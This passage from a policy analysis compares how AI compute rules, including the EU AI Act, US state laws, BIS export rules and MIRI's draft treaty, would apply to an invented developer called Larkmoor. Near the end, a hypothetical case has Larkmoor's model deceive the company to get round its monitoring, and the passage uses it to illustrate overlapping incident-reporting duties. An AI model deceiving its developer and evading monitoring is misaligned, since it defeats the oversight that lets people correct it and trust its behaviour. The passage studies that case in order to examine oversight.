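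Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a halt with no fixed end because nobody knows how long it will take to make ASI safe. Some AI companies hope to speed up that work by having AI systems do the safety research, but Scher's team doubts that early systems would be both capable and trustworthy enough.

Central registers of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government. The team replies that a race to ASI could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology, and that shared control and a narrow mandate would limit abuse of the treaty. That comparison is persuasive only to readers who expect companies to build an ASI that obeys them. The draft itself also concentrates power, because the Executive Council can amend the agreement for every member. Two governments could therefore change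 the obligations of all the others.

The draft allows military force as a last resort. A state with credible evidence that someone was developing ASI could first impose sanctions and then sabotage the project or destroy its chips. In an emergency, it could skip the sanctions. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto a finding against itself.

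Others might find the draft too lenient, because it leaves millions of AI chips working. At 40% of peak speed, Colossus 2 could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in half an hour and 10²⁷ FLOP in about 20 days. The draft gives an accused state five days just to explain itself. Scher and colleagues reply that inspectors would quickly notice a violation and that destroying the chips would sacrifice the benefits of existing AI, although a rogue state might then need a decade or more. They mention a compromise in which switches would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

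## One company under each rule: a worked comparison

Larkmoor is an invented American developer with revenue of $2 billion a year. It trained its main model on 100,000 H100s for 30 days, which at 40% of peak speed comes to 1.04 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It uses four sites:

| Site | H100s | Owner of the chips | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 45,000 | American cloud company | Training and research |
| Ohio | 35,000 | American cloud company | Training and research |
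| Sweden | 20,000 | American cloud company | Training and research |
| Malaysia | 20,000 | Larkmoor | 19,000 serve customers; 1,000 rented out |

Fast links connect the three training sites, where Larkmoor's researchers run experiments between training runs. In Malaysia, Larkmoor leases space from a local landlord. Since mid-2026 it has rented 1,000 of its H100s there to a Singaporean firm whose ultimate parent is in China. Larkmoor keeps the model's weights private and sells access worldwide, including in the EU, California, New York and Illinois.

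### The eight rules applied

The EU's AI Act applies because Larkmoor sells the model in Europe. The training run used ten times the compute threshold for systemic risk, so Larkmoor had to notify the European Commission and must keep assessing and securing the model while customers use it. The compute that serves those customers doesn't count towards the threshold, and the Swedish site makes no difference.

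Larkmoor is a large frontier developer under all three state laws, but it passed the compute threshold by only 4%. If it had planned and carried out a 28-day run, it would have used 9.7 × 10²⁵ operations and none of the three laws would have covered it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) counted only a handful of models above the threshold in July 2026, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Larkmoor reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, as the bill's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires. From January 2027 it will also report to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. Its duties cover training, internal use and release, but the laws don't measure inference.

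A cap on capabilities research would greatly slow Larkmoor's training. If its training sites do only capabilities research, that research uses 83% of its 120,000 chips. A 20% cap would leave 24,000 chips for it, and the same training run would take 125 days instead of 30. Larkmoor would publish its figures and open its records to an auditor, who would have to classify inference as well as training. Someone would also have to decide whether to count the tenant's 1,000 chips in the total, though this would change the allowance by only 200 chips.

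Under the American reporting proposal of 2024, Larkmoor would have had to tell BIS about the training run. It is less clear whether anyone would have had to report the cluster. No single site is above the threshold, even with 8-bit numbers. Linked together, the three sites are at almost twice the threshold with 8-bit numbers and just below it with 16-bit numbers. The cloud company, as the owner, would probably have made that report, whatever the chips were used for. It already has to report energy and water figures to the EU for the Swedish site, which draws about 20 MW, but a regulator would learn little about Larkmoor from them.

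The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for customer checks would not have covered Larkmoor as a customer, because its cloud provider would only have had to check foreign customers. In Malaysia, however, Larkmoor is the provider, so it would have had to identify the Singaporean firm and its owners, whether the firm was training models or running them. Larkmoor would probably never have had to report a large training run, since 1,000 H100s need about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

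The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence for the chips in Malaysia, whether they were used for training or inference. Larkmoor's 20,000 chips would have used 40% of Malaysia's basic quota. Larkmoor could not have qualified as a universal operator, because such an operator could keep no more than 7% of its chips in Malaysia and Larkmoor keeps all of its chips there. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the control on model weights also began with a licence requirement for every destination. Larkmoor would probably have had a better chance of approval than a Malaysian company, because it would have been sending the weights to itself.

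The remote-access rule applies because of the 1,000 chips Larkmoor rents out. They total 15.8 million TPP, above the 12 million limit, so Larkmoor needs a licence from BIS by 17 February 2027 to keep its tenant. BIS wrote the rule for computing power that can train or run advanced models. The tenant could avoid the rule by using the chips only for recommendations.

If the tenant had bought the 1,000 chips instead of renting them, the supplier would have needed a licence under the older control, as BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

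As long as Larkmoor rents 1,000 chips to this tenant, its supplier needs a licence for any further chips sent to the Malaysian site, even if Larkmoor will use them itself. Being American exempts Larkmoor only from the separate licence requirement for Malaysia. If the tenant left, Larkmoor could import chips without a licence, but its supplier would have to report each month's deliveries by the first business day of the next month. According to The National Law Review, the report must name the parties' ultimate parents and any additional end users, so BIS might learn about a new tenant from it.

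MIRI's draft treaty would have banned the training run, which was 104 times the treaty's limit. The United States and Sweden would have had to prevent it, if both had joined. Malaysia would have to put the site there under monitoring, but Larkmoor could keep serving its existing model from it. The tenant's 1,000 H100s could pass the threshold for approval in seven hours and reach the banned level in 29 days. The tenant's Chinese parent would matter much less than under the American rule, because China would be a leading member of the coalition. Koopmanschap and Barten list MIRI's draft as the only one of eight proposals that restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

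| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover Larkmoor? | Who has the duty | To whom | Training or inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Larkmoor | European Commission | Training sets the threshold; duties continue in use |
| State laws | In force in California; start in January 2027 in New York and Illinois | Yes, with all duties | Larkmoor | State agencies | Training sets the threshold; duties continue in use |
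| Cap on research compute | Proposed | Yes | Larkmoor | Auditor and public | Both |
| Reports on runs and clusters | Withdrawn before it took effect | Yes for the run, perhaps for the cluster | Larkmoor; cloud company | BIS | Training run; cluster for any use |
| Customer checks | Proposed, apparently stalled | Only as a provider | Larkmoor | Commerce Department | Identity checks for both; reports on training |
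| AI Diffusion Rule | Withdrawn, never enforced | Yes, in Malaysia | Chip supplier or Larkmoor | BIS | Both |
| Remote-access rule | In force | Yes, because of the tenant | Larkmoor; supplier for new chips | BIS | Both |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Proposed | Yes, with a ban on the training run | Member states | Coalition Technical Body | Both |

### Most compute moves to inference

Suppose Larkmoor retires its large model and trains a new one from scratch with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes less than three days. Larkmoor makes up for the shorter training by having the new model reason for longer and sample many answers. The 100,000 chips that used to train models now mostly run the new one.

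The new model is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so Larkmoor would keep only the lighter duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. The state laws cover anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so Larkmoor is still a large frontier developer, even though its only product is no longer a frontier model. It can release the new model without a transparency report. On a literal reading, even with little to examine, Illinois would still require an annual audit from 2028.

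The 2024 reporting proposal would also have stopped covering the cluster. With the chips mostly running inference, the cloud company could disconnect the three sites, and no single site would be large enough to require reporting. Under a research cap, Larkmoor would benefit if the inference served customers, but not if the model was doing capabilities research inside the company.

The import quota and the remote-access rule would apply as before because both are based on the number of chips. The draft treaty would still ban the new model, which is nine times over its limit, but would let Larkmoor keep running the old one.

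### The developer is based in Canada

If Larkmoor were a Canadian company with the same sites and customers, its duties in Europe would not change. On Crowell & Moring's reading, the state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, so Larkmoor's duties under those laws would not change either. New York's law has an explicit clause to that effect, while California's definitions don't mention where a developer is based.

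Under the two American proposals of 2024, the duty to report the training run would have moved from Larkmoor to the cloud company. BIS could no longer have required Larkmoor to report, because Larkmoor would not be an American company. The cloud company would have had to check Larkmoor's identity and report the run itself, because its customer would now be foreign. In Malaysia, where Larkmoor owns its chips, nobody would have had to check the tenant.

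If Larkmoor were Canadian, it would still need a licence for its tenant under the remote-access rule. It would also lose the exemption for American recipients, so its supplier would need a licence for every new delivery to Malaysia even if the tenant left. Little would have changed under the Diffusion Rule, which treated Canada as an ally. Washington would find it harder to impose a research cap on a Canadian company, but the treaty's limits would still apply at each site because they depend on where the site is.

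Moving to Beijing would affect Larkmoor far more, because its own use of the Swedish site would come to 317 million TPP, 26 times the limit in the remote-access rule. Its 80,000 chips in Texas and Ohio would still need no licence under that rule, because they are in the United States.

### Revenue falls below $500 million

Now suppose that Larkmoor is American again but its revenue drops to $400 million in 2027. The state laws use the previous calendar year's revenue, so Larkmoor remains a large frontier developer throughout 2027 and stops being one on 1 January 2028. According to Levi and colleagues, Illinois's framework and audit requirements begin that day, so Larkmoor would never have to meet them, even though it still had the same model and chips.

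During 2027, Larkmoor would still have to file a disclosure statement in New York. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From 2028, it would have only the basic duties of a smaller frontier developer, and the main fines would no longer apply to it.

The company's EU duties would remain, but the maximum fine would fall from about $60 million to €15 million. No other rule in the comparison has a revenue test. A company in financial trouble may spend less on security, so this is an awkward time for the states to reduce their oversight.

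### The company owns all its data centres

If Larkmoor bought the three training sites, their chips and the building in Malaysia, its duties under the EU and state laws would stay the same, but it could protect the hardware directly rather than through contracts with a cloud company and a landlord.

Regulators would lose an independent source of information. Under the 2024 reporting proposal, BIS could have compared Larkmoor's report on the training run with the cloud company's report on the cluster, but Larkmoor would now file both. A broader scheme of customer checks that included domestic developers would lose the cloud company as an outside observer. Larkmoor would also take over the EU energy filings for Sweden. In Malaysia, it would presumably become the operator responsible for disclosing chips under the planned data-centre law.

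The Diffusion Rule would have treated Larkmoor differently. It would now own 120,000 chips, 17% of them in Malaysia. To qualify as a universal operator, it would have had to cut its Malaysian site to 8,400 H100s or expand to about 286,000 worldwide. Otherwise it would have needed ordinary licences or approval as a national operator. The remote-access rule has no such percentages, and Larkmoor would need the same licence for its tenant whether or not it owned the building.

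### Overlaps, gaps and competing claims

The rules overlap most on the training run, which the EU and all three states each count, but they may not get the same total. The Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic data. The state laws list the original training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but don't mention synthetic data. If Larkmoor had trained for 28 days and used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data, its total would have been above 10²⁶ FLOP by the Commission's method but arguably below it under the state laws.

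The largest gap is in information about hardware. None of the rules in force requires anyone to tell a government that three linked sites hold 100,000 H100s for one developer. They also do not measure the computing done by the 19,000 chips that serve Larkmoor's customers. The most urgent licence application concerns the 1,000 chips Larkmoor rents out, less than 1% of the total.

Larkmoor might avoid even that application by cutting the rental to 757 H100s. But Holland & Knight notes that the rule can extend to providing models to Chinese companies. If BIS also counted the chips Larkmoor used to run models for those companies, the equivalent of one chip would put it back over the limit.

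Several governments can also require reports on the same event. Suppose that in March 2027 the model, running in Malaysia, deceives Larkmoor to get round its monitoring and materially increases catastrophic risk. Larkmoor would have 72 hours to report this to New York and Illinois and 15 days to report it to California. It might also have to report a serious incident to the EU's AI Office. If someone's life was in immediate danger, Larkmoor would have 24 hours under the state laws to alert an appropriate authority, which might well be the Malaysian police. Malaysia's planned data-centre law, as the government has described it, would not require a report on the model.

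The federal government could simplify the American part of this comparison. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order of December 2025 directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting standard that would override state laws. It is uncertain whether the commission could override them without clear authority from Congress.

Competing claims to regulate the Malaysian site could be harder to reconcile. The United States bases its claim on the chips and on Larkmoor's nationality, while Malaysia governs the building and the business done there. If BIS refused the licence in February, Larkmoor would have to end the rental or risk losing access to new American chips. The tenant could then sue for breach of contract, and a court in Malaysia or Singapore would have to decide whether the American export rule excused Larkmoor.
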